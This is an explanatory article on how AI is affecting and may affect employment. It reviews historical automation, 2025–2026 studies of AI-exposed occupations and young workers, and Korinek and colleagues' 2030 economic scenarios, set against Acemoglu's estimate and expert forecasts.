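In the forty years before 1987, the displacement of workers by automation and their reinstatement through new tasks almost cancelled out. After 1987, displacement was twice as large as reinstatement, and the difference of 0.35 per cent a year adds up to about 10 per cent over three decades. Rising productivity still increased the demand for labour overall, but more slowly than before.

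Acemoglu and Restrepo did not count tasks directly. They infer these figures from changes in each industry's labour share that prices do not explain, treating a fall as displacement and a rise as reinstatement. If labour's share fell because unions weakened, for example, their method could count that fall as automation. The slowdown after 1987 is therefore plausible but uncertain, and its causes are even less certain.

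### Workers and horses

In 1983 the economist Wassily Leontief predicted that people would become less important to production, as horses had. Tractors and lorries did the horses' work more cheaply, and the number of horses and mules in the United States fell from over 20 million around 1915 to about 3 million by 1960. The economy grew a great deal over those years, but this didn't help the horses because there was little other work for them.

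The standard reply is that people can move to new tasks. Acemoglu and Restrepo argue in *The Race between Man and Machine* (2018) that people, unlike horses, have a comparative advantage in new and more complex tasks. The record since 1940 supports them, as does the case of the telephone operators. Mechanical switches could connect calls but not type letters, so young women who would once have worked the switchboards could work as typists instead.

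The reply depends on new tasks continuing to appear, and on machines being worse at them or more expensive for long enough to make them worth learning. The handloom weavers show that this period can be short even when each machine does only one thing. Spinning machines made weaving a well-paid trade, and the power loom ruined it within about a generation. If an AI system could learn a new task as quickly as a person and do it for less, workers would have no such period.

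In 1817 David Ricardo, one of the founders of modern economics, wrote that no new machine entirely replaces human labour. By 1821 he had changed his mind about machinery, and Acemoglu and Johnson think this was probably because of what had happened to the weavers. In a letter that year he wrote that if machines could do all the work that labour then did, there would be no demand for labour. His condition covers only the work that existed in 1821, so people could still earn a living from new tasks, provided that machines could not do those more cheaply too.

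## Has AI reduced employment so far?

By the end of 2026, no study had shown that AI had reduced total employment. There is better evidence that employers are hiring fewer young people for jobs in which AI can do much of the work, but economists disagree about how much of this decline AI has caused.

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics has identified 18 occupations as exposed to AI, with about 10 million jobs between them. According to Bloomberg Tax's *US Is Starting to See Heavy Job Losses* (2026), employment in these occupations fell by 0.2 per cent between May 2024 and May 2025, while total employment grew by 0.8 per cent. If it had grown at the same rate as total employment, these occupations would have had about 100,000 more jobs. Employment fell much more than the group average for customer service representatives and some kinds of secretary.

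### How economists measure exposure

Many studies use the ratings from *GPTs are GPTs* (Tyna Eloundou, Sam Manning, Pamela Mishkin and Daniel Rock, 2024). The ratings are based on O*NET, a database of the tasks in about 1,000 American occupations. A task counts as exposed if a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, could at least halve the time it takes without making the result worse. In the most common version, a task counts only half if the model would need extra software to do this. An occupation's score is the share of its tasks that are exposed. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues, 2026) uses a version of the scores that averages 0.07 for construction and 0.74 for computing and mathematics.

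These ratings describe what AI could do and do not separate automation from augmentation. Anthropic's Economic Index instead records what people do with Claude. It matches conversations to O*NET tasks and sorts them by whether the user hands the task over to the model or works on it with the model. Scores based on actual use can be very low. Claude's users automate nearly 5 per cent of medical records technicians' tasks, for example, according to Dodini and Smith's *Job postings show early signs of AI automation impact*. The index covers only one company's models, though, and its scores change as people find new uses for them.

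### Fewer young people in exposed jobs

The most detailed evidence on young workers comes from ADP, a payroll company whose clients employ more than 26 million Americans. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) tracks a fixed set of these clients, with between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers, every month from January 2021 to June 2026. It ranks occupations by Eloundou and colleagues' ratings and divides them into fifths.

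Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, total employment at these firms rose by about 6 per cent, and employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations rose by about 4 per cent. Among people aged 22 to 25, however, employment fell by about 11 per cent in the two most exposed fifths and grew by about 10 per cent in the other three. Employment of young people in the exposed occupations was therefore 19 per cent lower than if it had grown as fast as in the other occupations (0.89/1.10 = 0.81). There was no comparable gap among older workers.

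The gap is still growing. By the same calculation, it was 15 per cent in July 2025. Many earlier articles quote 13 per cent, but that figure came from a different method, so comparing it with 19 per cent exaggerates how fast the gap has widened.

Although the gap is 19 per cent, total employment of 22- to 25-year-olds at these firms fell by only 1.9 per cent, because less exposed occupations took on more of them. The gap comes from slower hiring in exposed occupations, not from employers pushing young people out. Since 2022 the rate at which young workers leave their jobs has fallen at least as much in the most exposed occupations as in the least exposed. Workers leave this age group when they turn 26, so an employer that stops recruiting will soon have few young workers even if it dismisses nobody. German manufacturers responded to robots in much the same way, by hiring fewer young people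 rather than dismissing workers.

California may be a partial exception. *California AI-Unemployment Tracker (CAIT)* (Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues, 2026) uses the state's unemployment insurance claims to track job losses related to AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues say the Californian evidence suggests higher layoff rates among college-educated workers in occupations exposed to AI.

Job advertisements also point to weaker hiring. Dodini and Smith compared occupations within the same industry in Texas, so a slump in one industry, such as technology, could not explain the result by itself. By early 2025, advertisements for an occupation had fallen by about 8 per cent for every additional 10 percentage points of its tasks that AI could automate. They estimate that AI reduced the total number of online job advertisements in Texas by much less, 2.6 per cent in 2025.

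If AI is responsible, employment should fall in occupations where people use it to replace work, but not where they use it to assist. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested this with records of how people use Claude. Among 22- to 25-year-olds, employment growth was about 10 percentage points lower in occupations that scored one standard deviation higher on automation, and this link weakened steadily with age. Collaborative use had no clear link to young people's employment, but it was associated with growth about 2 percentage points higher among workers aged 41 to 49.

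This pattern is the study's best evidence that AI is involved, because interest rates or the pandemic would not obviously produce it. But the labels describe how people chat with Claude, and Claude assigned them. An employer could hire fewer juniors because a collaborative chatbot makes its senior staff more productive, and that would not appear as automation in these data.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that LLMs are good at what people learn from textbooks and bad at what they learn on the job. New graduates have plenty of textbook knowledge but little job experience. Young people's employment grew more slowly in occupations that rely on formal knowledge, but the relationship is no longer statistically significant once the researchers control for how many workers in each occupation have degrees.

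Pay has changed much less than employment. Base salaries grew at similar rates in more and less exposed occupations, although the payroll data leave out bonuses and shares, which matter most in highly paid exposed jobs. Employers may be slow to adjust salaries. Alternatively, AI may be raising pay where it takes over the easy tasks and lowering it where it takes over the expert ones, as Autor and Thompson's model predicts, which would leave average pay almost unchanged.

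ADP's clients are larger than typical American firms and employ more people in exposed occupations. Between 2022 and 2024, young people's employment at these clients grew 13 percentage points less in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth. In the American Community Survey, which is national, the gap was only 2 points and could be due to chance. The gaps in the two sources are similar for professional, information and financial services, at 23 and 21 points, but differ for education, health and public administration, where the survey shows exposed occupations growing faster. The Census Bureau changed how it weights the survey in 2024, which may explain part of the discrepancy. The evidence is therefore stronger for the decline in white-collar business services than for the 19 per cent figure for the country as a whole.

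### Rival explanations

Exposed occupations differ from others in many ways besides exposure. More of their workers have degrees, more can work from home, and many work in industries that expanded quickly during the pandemic. Brynjolfsson and colleagues checked how far such differences could account for the gap in employment growth between the most and least exposed fifths for workers aged 22 to 25:

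| Differences allowed for | Gap, November 2022 to June 2026 |
|---|---|
| None | −17.9 percentage points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 |
| Scope for working from home | −15.2 |
| Share of workers with a degree | −9.1 |
| All three | −8.0 |

With all three adjustments, the gap is no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. Most of the reduction comes from adjusting for education, and it is unclear whether that adjustment is appropriate. If something else has hurt graduates, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, then it is right to adjust for education. But if AI hurts graduates because it can do what they learned at university, the adjustment removes part of AI's effect. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore treat the two estimates, 9 and 18 points, as a range. Education cannot be the whole explanation, because even among occupations where fewer than 30 per cent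 of workers have a degree, the exposed ones did worse.

Interest rates are another serious explanation, because the Federal Reserve began raising them in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT's release. Frank and colleagues used monthly records of unemployment benefit claims to estimate how likely workers in each broad occupational group were to be claiming. Workers in occupations exposed to AI are usually much less likely to claim than others. This gap began to narrow in early 2022, but exposed workers' likelihood of claiming levelled off after ChatGPT's release, when it should have risen if AI were the cause. Frank and colleagues find a large apparent effect of exposure after the release if they ignore interest rates, but it almost disappears once they allow exposed occupations to react differently to rates.

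This result conflicts less with the payroll data than it seems to. New graduates often cannot claim unemployment insurance, so most claims come from people who had already held jobs. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also find no gap among experienced workers. Both studies suggest that AI had not caused widespread job losses among established workers.

Frank and colleagues' evidence on graduates is harder to reconcile with the idea that AI has reduced employment. They analysed more than 10 million LinkedIn profiles and found that people who graduated in 2021 or later entered jobs exposed to AI at lower rates than earlier graduates had, but this gap opened months before ChatGPT was released. After the release, graduates found jobs faster if their courses had covered more of the material LLMs can handle. These graduates also earned more in their first job if it was in a highly exposed occupation.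 One would expect the opposite if employers no longer needed that knowledge.

Employers had also hired unusually heavily for exposed jobs during the pandemic, and some of the later decline was a correction. In the payroll data, young people's employment in the most exposed occupations, relative to the least exposed, rose 13 percentage points above its 2018–2019 level by mid-2020. By November 2022 it had returned to roughly that level. A correction could have ended there, but young people's relative employment then fell about another 17 points. Excluding technology firms or computer occupations changes the estimates little.

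The timing suggests that the earliest part of the decline had other causes, while the most recent part is harder to explain without AI. Frank and colleagues' job histories end in December 2024 and their benefit records in October 2025. The payroll gap kept widening after that, until June 2026, even though interest rates had stopped rising and then fallen. Meanwhile, AI systems became far more capable. Interest rates may still have contributed. Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge that their measure of sensitivity to rates predates 2020 and mainly reflects goods-producing industries, so it may miss how higher rates affected office work.

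A general slowdown in hiring could also hit exposed occupations harder, even if AI had no effect. Many of these occupations require a degree, so people tend to enter them at 22 or later, and a hiring freeze reduces the number of workers in the age group that the payroll study examines. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that they find a similar gap in jobs that do not require a degree and among 18- to 21-year-olds.

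The labour market has slowed in general. The St. Louis Fed's *How Shifts in Labor Supply and Demand Shape Outcomes for Young Workers* (2026) finds that a fall in job openings of all kinds explains more of young people's difficulties between April 2023 and December 2025 than any other factor, although demand for AI-related jobs accounts for a meaningful share. Unemployment has also risen among young people without degrees, who are much less likely to work in occupations exposed to AI. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* takes this as a sign that AI is probably not driving the weak labour market. This is a good reason to doubt that AI is the main cause for young people in general, but AI could still be making matters worse for graduates.

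Remote work is harder to rule out as an explanation. In *The Broken Ladder*, Lambert and Schindler find that the link between AI exposure and weaker employment shrinks considerably once they account for remote work, perhaps because juniors are harder to train at a distance. Brynjolfsson and colleagues followed the same method as closely as they could and still found a link. They think the results differ because Lambert and Schindler used online profiles and job advertisements instead of payrolls.

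### Why graduate unemployment did not jump in 2026

If employers are hiring fewer young people for jobs exposed to AI, unemployment among new graduates might rise sharply. In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) looked for such a rise in June, July and August 2026. They compared these months with the same months of the previous four years, because graduate unemployment is always highest in summer, by almost 2 percentage points. They used the Current Population Survey, the monthly household survey used to calculate the official unemployment rate, and studied people aged 22 to 25 with a bachelor's degree who had left education.

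Unemployment among young graduates did not rise significantly relative to that of older graduates or of young people without degrees. The official rate leaves out people who want a job but have not looked for one in the past four weeks. Counting them adds nearly 2 percentage points to the young graduates' rate, but it still did not rise significantly in 2026.

This is good evidence against a sudden collapse, but very weak evidence for or against a gradual decline. The payroll gap had already reached 15 per cent by July 2025, so the summers that Fairlie and Wu use for comparison include some of the decline. Recent graduates are also a small part of the survey, which makes moderate changes hard to detect.

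The unemployment rate also excludes graduates who settle for a different job, such as a computer science graduate who wanted to be a programmer and now works in a shop. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a US Census Bureau working paper, compares college majors by their exposure to AI. For new graduates of the most exposed majors, initial employment fell by 5 percentage points and earnings by 13 per cent, partly because more of them went into lower-paying industries. If young people respond to fewer openings by accepting worse jobs, their earnings will fall before their unemployment rises much. Telephone operators who found other work after AT&T automated its exchanges also tended to move into lower-paid occupations.

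### Do the unemployed take longer to find work?

Federal Reserve economists agree that layoffs do not explain weak employment in occupations exposed to AI, but they disagree about whether people who have lost these jobs now have more trouble finding work.

In *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI*, Kaymak (2026) of the Cleveland Fed finds that unemployment has risen more in occupations exposed to AI since late 2022, especially among the young, because people take longer to find work. *Artificial Intelligence and Labor Market Reallocation*, by Ahn and Carollo (2026) of the Federal Reserve Board, reaches a similar conclusion by combining exposure ratings with a measure of adoption, the share of job advertisements that ask for AI skills. Workers who score high on both still have lower unemployment than others, but their chances of finding a job have fallen more.

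Richmond Fed economists Borovičková and Macaluso (2026), in *Worker Types, AI Exposure and the Recent Decline in Job-Finding Rates*, use a third kind of exposure score, which measures how far an occupation's tasks overlap with what AI patents describe. They report that job-finding has fallen most since 2023 among people in highly exposed occupations. Between November 2022 and September 2025, the job-finding rate also fell by an unusually large 13 percentage points for people who are almost always in work, and by 2 points for those who are unemployed more often. The fall was modest for people looking for their first job.

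In *Young workers' employment drops in occupations with high AI exposure*, Atkinson and Yamco of the Dallas Fed find that young people coming from outside the labour force, such as students, have become less likely to go straight into a job in an AI-exposed occupation. Among people who are already unemployed, however, job-finding rates have fallen about equally whatever the exposure of their last occupation.

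Some of this disagreement comes from how the studies define a new entrant. Borovičková and Macaluso look at newcomers who are unemployed. Atkinson and Yamco also count people who start work as soon as they enter the labour force, so they can detect a decline in the number of students who go directly from university into an exposed job. The survey also records an unemployed person's last occupation, not the one they want. If a computer science graduate never finds work as a programmer and loses a job in a café, the survey records them as an unemployed café worker. Studies that sort the unemployed by occupation therefore tend to miss the graduates who may be most affected.

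That does not explain why the studies disagree about experienced workers. The studies use different exposure scores and divide workers differently, but Ahn and Carollo start from the same ratings as Atkinson and Yamco and still find a larger fall in job-finding among exposed workers. Studies also disagree about unemployment itself. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* cites a 2025 study by Eckhardt and Goldschlag in which unemployment rose less in more exposed occupations, the opposite of Kaymak's finding.

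Older people who lose their jobs may find it harder to get new ones. *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports on Goldman Sachs research into workers displaced from jobs exposed to AI. Those aged 35 and over suffered most, and finding a new job took about five weeks longer. So the main harm from AI could be that young people struggle to find a first job and older people struggle to replace a lost one.

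All estimates for the whole economy are small. Atkinson and Yamco calculate that if every young person missing from occupations exposed to AI had become unemployed, the national unemployment rate would be only 0.1 percentage points higher. Ahn and Carollo estimate that the natural rate of unemployment, the level that remains when the economy is neither booming nor in recession, has risen by about 0.2 percentage points since LLMs arrived, but they stress that this is very uncertain.

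A companion article, *Aggregate or Structural?* (Borovičková and Macaluso, 2026), breaks down the fall since July 2023 in the rate at which people leave unemployment. Workers in occupations less exposed to AI account for about half of it. Exposed workers with steady careers account for at most a third, because few of the unemployed are in this group. The article attributes that part to AI, but anything else that weakened demand for programmers and financial analysts after 2022 would produce the same pattern.

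The decline may not be permanent. Ahn and Carollo see recent signs of recovery in job-finding among the workers most exposed to AI. The *AI Labor Market Tracker* (2026) from Revelio Labs, which sells workforce data, shows the gap in job advertisements between the most and least exposed occupations narrowing from 40 per cent in July 2026 to 29 per cent in September. A gap that changes this much in two months is a poor guide to the long-term trend.

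### Comparing people and firms that use AI

Studies of employers' actual use of AI, which exposure scores do not measure, have mostly found little effect on jobs or pay. According to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026), Yale Budget Lab, a policy research centre, reported on 14 October 2026 that it had found no connection between its measures of AI use and employment or unemployment. The mix of occupations had not clearly shifted in line with AI's arrival either. These results are consistent with the payroll data, which show no economy-wide job loss. But a decline among workers in their early twenties would be easy to miss in national totals, since people aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the workers in the ADP sample.

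In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Humlum and Vestergaard linked Danish surveys about chatbots to administrative records. Frank and colleagues describe a second wave of the Danish data, which shows almost universal use of chatbots in workplaces that support them, but no measurable effect on earnings. Chatbot users and non-users earned different wages, but they already did before ChatGPT, so a study that compared them only after its release could easily have mistaken the old difference for an effect of AI. However, comparing workers' earnings leaves out the people whom employers decided not to hire, and most American studies find the change in hiring.

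Brynjolfsson and colleagues could not tell which of ADP's clients use AI, because ADP removes client names from the data, so they compared states instead. Young people's employment in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI fell by about 19 per cent in the states with the most Claude use per worker, and fell least in the states with the least. This is what one would expect if AI were the cause, but states that adopt AI early also tend to have more technology firms, which had other reasons to stop hiring.

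Brynjolfsson and colleagues would like frequent records of every job, with each worker's age and occupation, to study how far their findings apply to the whole country. Isolating the effect of AI would also require knowing when each firm started using it and for which tasks. Even then, firms that adopt AI might change their staffing for other reasons. A growing firm might buy AI while hiring more people, and a struggling firm might buy it to save money while cutting staff it would have cut anyway. And if firms that use AI take customers from firms that do not, comparing them will count jobs that moved between firms as jobs that AI created.

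Feigenbaum and Gross could largely avoid the problem that adopters choose whether to use a technology, because AT&T automated its telephone exchanges city by city. A comparable test of AI would need some firms or regions to get access earlier than others for reasons unrelated to their prospects, such as a supplier rolling out its software in random order. Researchers would then have to follow everyone looking for work in those places, including people who never got a first job.

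## How much could AI disrupt work by 2030?

AI has not measurably reduced total employment, but in mid-2026 people were still using it for only a small part of the work it could do. In their September 2026 paper for the Anthropic Institute, Korinek and colleagues use the task model to calculate how wider use would affect US jobs and incomes by the start of 2030. They present three scenarios without assigning probabilities to them.

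Anthropic sells AI, and some of the paper's starting figures come from records of how people use Claude, so readers have reason to check the assumptions. The paper lists all of them, and anyone can change the main ones in Anthropic's online tool, *What will our economic future look like?*, to see how the results change.

### What goes into the scenarios

The model divides workers into two groups. Cognitive occupations, meaning management, professional, sales and office jobs, employ 62 per cent of American workers. The other group includes builders, drivers, cooks and electricians. AI affects only the tasks of the cognitive group, and six main inputs describe how:

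| Input | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all labour tasks that AI affects | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Diffusion: how often people use AI for those tasks | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Gain per task, in log points | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.80 |
| Share of AI use that is automation | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New tasks for each task automated | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Ease of finding work in the other group | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.04 |

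Korinek and colleagues estimate that in mid-2026 AI affected 14 per cent of tasks and that people used it about 10 per cent of the times those tasks came up. This implies that AI was used for about 1.4 per cent of the economy's work. By 2030, that share is 4 per cent in the modest scenario, 12 per cent in the substantial one and 30 per cent in the extreme one. The extreme scenario therefore requires a twentyfold increase in three and a half years.

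Log points express proportional changes. A gain of 0.45 means a task costs 36 per cent less, or that the same resources produce 57 per cent more of it. A gain of 0.80 more than doubles productivity. Field trials and the most advanced firms suggest gains of 0.30 to 0.45 today. An estimate from conversations with Claude is much higher: 1.6, which would be a fivefold speed-up.

The other three inputs determine how much a given amount of AI disrupts work. About half of the use of Claude's chat service already looks like automation, as does about three quarters of the use by software that calls the model directly. Since 1987, the United States has added roughly one new task for every two automated. The last input compares searching for a job in the other group with searching in one's own, which counts as 1. Its normal value is 0.17, based on the roughly one in seven Americans who change group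 when they find a job. Korinek and colleagues lower it in the two faster scenarios because managers and professionals rarely make this move and many people would be trying at once.

### From cheaper tasks to a richer economy

Total factor productivity is the output an economy gets from given amounts of labour and capital. When a task becomes cheaper, productivity rises by roughly the cost saving times the task's share of all costs. For the substantial scenario, Korinek and colleagues calculate

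0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45 ≈ 0.032

Labour accounts for 60 per cent of costs. AI affects 30 per cent of workers' tasks, people use it for those tasks 40 per cent of the time, and each use saves 0.45 log points. Productivity therefore rises by about 3 per cent.

The same multiplication gives a productivity effect of 0.7 per cent for the modest scenario and about 14 per cent for the extreme one. The extreme scenario has 2.5 times as many affected tasks, three times the diffusion and 2.7 times the gain, which multiply to make the effect 20 times as large.

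Gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything the economy produces, rises by more than productivity. In the substantial scenario it ends up 8.3 per cent higher than without AI, mainly because the economy also builds 14 per cent more capital to run the tasks machines have taken over.

### The three scenarios

The results are for the start of 2030. GDP and wages are percentage differences from an economy without AI.

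| | No AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP | – | +1.6 | +8.3 | +32.4 |
| GDP growth, per year | 2.0% | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Labour share | 60.0% | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Cognitive wage | – | +0.4 | −0.3 | −11.5 |
| Wage in other occupations | – | +1.1 | +5.9 | +33.6 |
| Unemployment, cognitive workers | 2.9% | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
| Unemployment, all workers | 3.8% | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

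In the modest scenario, AI adds about ten months of ordinary growth over four years, which would be hard to notice. In the substantial scenario, the economy grows faster than it did at the height of the dot-com boom, but unemployment is 4.6 per cent, which would not cause much alarm. The larger change is in labour's share of income, which falls by four percentage points in four years, almost as much as it fell in the four decades after 1980.

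The extreme scenario has no precedent. Total labour income nevertheless stays almost exactly where it would have been without AI, because workers receive a smaller share of a larger economy:

0.45 × 1.32 ≈ 0.60

In the extreme scenario, the whole increase in GDP goes to the owners of capital. Labour's total income stays about the same, but a large share of it shifts from cognitive workers to other workers. If income in 2030 would have been 100 without AI, with 40 going to capital, about 37 to cognitive workers and 23 to everyone else, then in this scenario capital receives about 73, cognitive workers 26 and other workers 34. Cognitive workers lose nearly a third of their income because there are 21.5 per cent fewer cognitive jobs than in mid-2026, and each pays 11.5 per cent less than it would have without AI. Electricians and builders gain because demand for their work is higher in the richer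 economy and few former office workers can do it.

The economy gains nearly three times what cognitive workers lose, which is enough to compensate them. Korinek and colleagues estimate that this would cost about 9 per cent of GDP, roughly the combined size of Social Security and Medicare, the main US programmes for older people. They know of no transfers on that scale in response to technological change.

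### Which assumptions matter most

Two assumptions shared by all three scenarios also have large effects. One is how readily investors supply more capital. Korinek and colleagues assume that the capital stock grows by 3 per cent for every 1 per cent rise in its rental price. In the extreme scenario, this leaves the average wage 9.7 per cent higher than without AI. If the capital stock grew by only 1 per cent for the same rise in price, the average wage would be 9.2 per cent lower. If investors supplied any amount of capital at an unchanged return, the average wage would be 30 per cent higher.

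The other is how quickly cognitive wages fall when demand for cognitive work falls. The paper assumes that wages move half of the remaining distance to their new level each year. In the extreme scenario, if wages adjusted at once, they would fall 42 per cent below where they would have been without AI, but hardly any extra cognitive workers would be unemployed. If wages adjusted very slowly, people who kept their jobs would earn slightly more than without AI, but 24 per cent of cognitive workers would be out of work. There is no agreed estimate of this speed, so the 17.9 per cent unemployment figure is much less certain than its precision suggests.

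The scenarios also pair faster AI progress with more automation, fewer new tasks and greater difficulty changing occupation, though the model doesn't require these to go together. Korinek and colleagues try one other combination, in which AI advances as in the substantial scenario but disrupts work as in the extreme one, and capital is in short supply. GDP rises by 7.2 per cent, and compensating cognitive workers would use up 84 per cent of the gain. Workers can therefore do very badly even if AI advances at a middling pace.

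The model leaves out some things that would make outcomes worse for workers. It assumes no advances in robotics, which is a large part of why wages outside offices rise by a third in the extreme scenario. Robots that could wire a house would compete with electricians just as displaced office workers were entering the trade. The model also assumes that all workers within a group earn the same, and that someone who changes group immediately earns the new group's full wage. This is optimistic, since the Pennsylvanian workers who lost long-held jobs in the 1980s took a lasting cut in earnings. Finally, the model omits financial crises and the possibility that people who lose their jobs spend less and so cause further job losses.

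Other omissions could make the model's estimate of growth too low. In the model, AI speeds up research, but physical work such as experiments limits the speedup. Even in the extreme scenario, the stock of ideas is only 0.6 per cent larger by 2030. The model also omits the loop in which AI research produces better AI, which produces more research. Korinek and colleagues therefore regard their estimate of AI's effect on innovation as a likely lower bound.

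The scenarios hardly differ before 2028, so the small effects on employment so far are consistent with all three. Korinek told Axios in *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026) that "the next year or two" would show how fast capabilities, adoption and productivity were rising. An unrelated shock, such as a recession, could make those signals hard to interpret.

### A much lower estimate

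Daron Acemoglu uses the same kind of multiplication and gets a very small number. Acemoglu (2024), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, estimates how much AI could raise American productivity over ten years:

1. AI could affect about 20 per cent of labour tasks, weighted by wages.
2. Using AI would be profitable for 23 per cent of those, which leaves 4.6 per cent of tasks.
3. Each of these tasks would need 27 per cent less labour, which lowers its total cost by 14.4 per cent.

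Multiplying these figures (0.20 × 0.23 × 0.144) gives a productivity gain of 0.66 per cent over the whole decade. GDP would rise by about 1 per cent, or by up to 1.56 per cent if firms invest as heavily as they did with earlier automation. Acemoglu thinks even these estimates may be too high, because the experiments behind the 27 per cent figure covered tasks that are easy for AI to learn. Allowing for harder tasks, such as those where success depends on context and is difficult to measure, lowers the productivity gain to 0.53 per cent.

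The modest scenario reaches a similar gain by 2030. Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) also projects a gain in this range, with GDP 1.5 per cent higher by 2035.

Acemoglu's estimate and the substantial scenario differ almost entirely in their inputs. Acemoglu expects AI to be worth using for 4.6 per cent of tasks after ten years, while the substantial scenario has people using it for 12 per cent after about five. His profitability figure of 23 per cent comes from a study of computer vision, which firms often had to adapt to each use at considerable expense. That figure is probably too low for current systems, because a general-purpose model that already handles text, images and code is cheaper to apply to a new task. His figure for cost savings comes from experiments published in 2023, which used much weaker models than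 today's.

Acemoglu also leaves out AI's effect on science because he does not expect AI to produce large scientific advances within ten years. A post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), objects that a ten-year estimate would be misleading if large gains arrived in years 10 to 15. The objection matters less for forecasts that end in 2030, since new ideas take time to raise output.

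He also points out that GDP can rise because a country invests more, which means people consume less in the meantime. This applies to the higher forecasts too. In the substantial scenario, extra capital accounts for more than half of the rise in GDP, so 8.3 per cent overstates how much better off people would be in 2030.

### What experts expect

Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, separated forecasts about AI from forecasts about the economy. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, they surveyed 69 economists, 52 experts from AI companies and policy organisations, 38 forecasters with excellent records and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. Respondents gave probabilities for three descriptions of AI in 2030:

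- **Slow:** AI is a capable assistant. It can do half of the freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person a day.
- **Moderate:** AI can do almost all freelance software jobs that would take five days, and driverless taxis can go anywhere that people can drive.
- **Rapid:** AI surpasses people in most cognitive and physical tasks, and robots can work in any home or factory.

An ability counted only if AI was as cheap and reliable as people are today, but firms did not have to be using it. On average, economists gave the moderate description a 47 per cent probability and the rapid one 14 per cent. But their median forecast for growth in 2030 was only 2.5 per cent a year, about half a point above most official and private forecasts.

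Assuming rapid AI progress, economists gave a median forecast for 2050 of 3.5 per cent growth a year. In that scenario, they also expected the share of adults who have or want a job to fall from 62.6 per cent in 2025 to 59.1 per cent in 2030 and 55 per cent in 2050. They attributed about half of the fall by 2050, or about 10 million jobs, to AI.

The extreme scenario has growth of 15.4 per cent, even without the robots included in the rapid description. Economists' 80 per cent range for growth in 2050 was only 1 to 7 per cent. They pointed out that electricity and computers took decades to raise productivity, that power stations and data centres take years to build, and that the population is ageing. In the model's terms, they expect AI to be able to do a lot of work long before firms assign that work to it.

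In the extreme scenario, people use AI on 60 per cent of the occasions when it could help. Korinek and colleagues describe this as slower than the recent spread of language models, but acknowledge that earlier technologies spread much more slowly. Opening a chatbot is also far easier than reorganising a company around one, so chatbot use is a weak guide to how quickly firms will automate.

Marginal Revolution's *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* (2026) quotes a breakdown in which disagreement about AI's capabilities accounts for only 5.2 per cent of the variation in respondents' forecasts. Most of the rest is disagreement about what AI of a given ability would do to the economy, so knowing exactly how capable AI will be in 2030 would resolve little of the disagreement. The 14 per cent probability of rapid progress may be out of date, because the survey closed in February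 2026 and AI has advanced quickly since. The forecasts of what rapid progress would do are less likely to be out of date, because they are conditional on that progress.

### What the American public expects

Korinek and colleagues also surveyed 10,980 US adults in August 2026. They listed eight tasks, from writing routine business emails to making a discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize, and asked when AI would be able to do each as well as a skilled professional. Fifty-two per cent expected that by 2030 AI would be able to run a small online business with no employees. Thirty-nine per cent expected a Nobel-level discovery by then, while 40 per cent said it would never happen.

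The median respondent expected AI to be able to do six of the eight tasks by 2030, but expected people to use it for only 40 per cent of what it could do. About half of that use would be automation. Someone who lost a job to AI would need about eight months to find work in a new occupation, compared with about three months for a normal job search.

The survey did not ask people to forecast GDP or unemployment, so Korinek and colleagues ran the model on the answers of the 3,259 people who had answered every question the model needed. The median results were GDP 8.6 per cent higher than without AI and unemployment of 4.6 per cent, very close to the substantial scenario. This is partly because the inputs that the survey did not cover, such as the number of new tasks, kept their values from that scenario.

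The median cognitive worker also thought that by 2030 AI would be able to do tasks that take up only 27 per cent of their own working hours, whereas the list of eight tasks implied 71 per cent. If the model used 27 per cent, AI would affect about 17 per cent of all labour tasks, less than in even the modest scenario. Workers may know things about their jobs that a list of eight tasks can't capture, or they may be reluctant to think that AI could replace them.

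### Could layoffs cause a slump?

In all three scenarios, people buy whatever the economy can produce. *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*, written as a memo from June 2028, describes what might happen if they did not. The investment research firm Citrini Research published it with the investor Alap Shah in February 2026. They called it a scenario, not a prediction, but it helped push the S&P 500 index of American shares down by more than 1 per cent, according to the CHRO Association's *The blog post that rattled Wall Street*.

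The scenario depends on a loop:

1. AI improves, and firms lay off white-collar workers and spend part of the savings on more AI.
2. The people who lost their jobs spend less, and those still in work save more in case they are next.
3. Firms that sell to consumers lose revenue and try to protect their profits by replacing more workers with AI.
4. Spending falls again, and people who can no longer afford their mortgages spread the trouble to lenders.

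In Citrini Research's story, by mid-2028 unemployment is 10.2 per cent, share prices have fallen 38 per cent and the labour share has fallen to 46 per cent. Unemployment and the labour share are close to their values in the extreme scenario, but GDP in that scenario is a third higher than without AI, while in Citrini's story the economy has gone into recession. Citrini argues that white-collar layoffs would do unusual damage because the best-paid tenth of Americans account for more than half of consumer spending.

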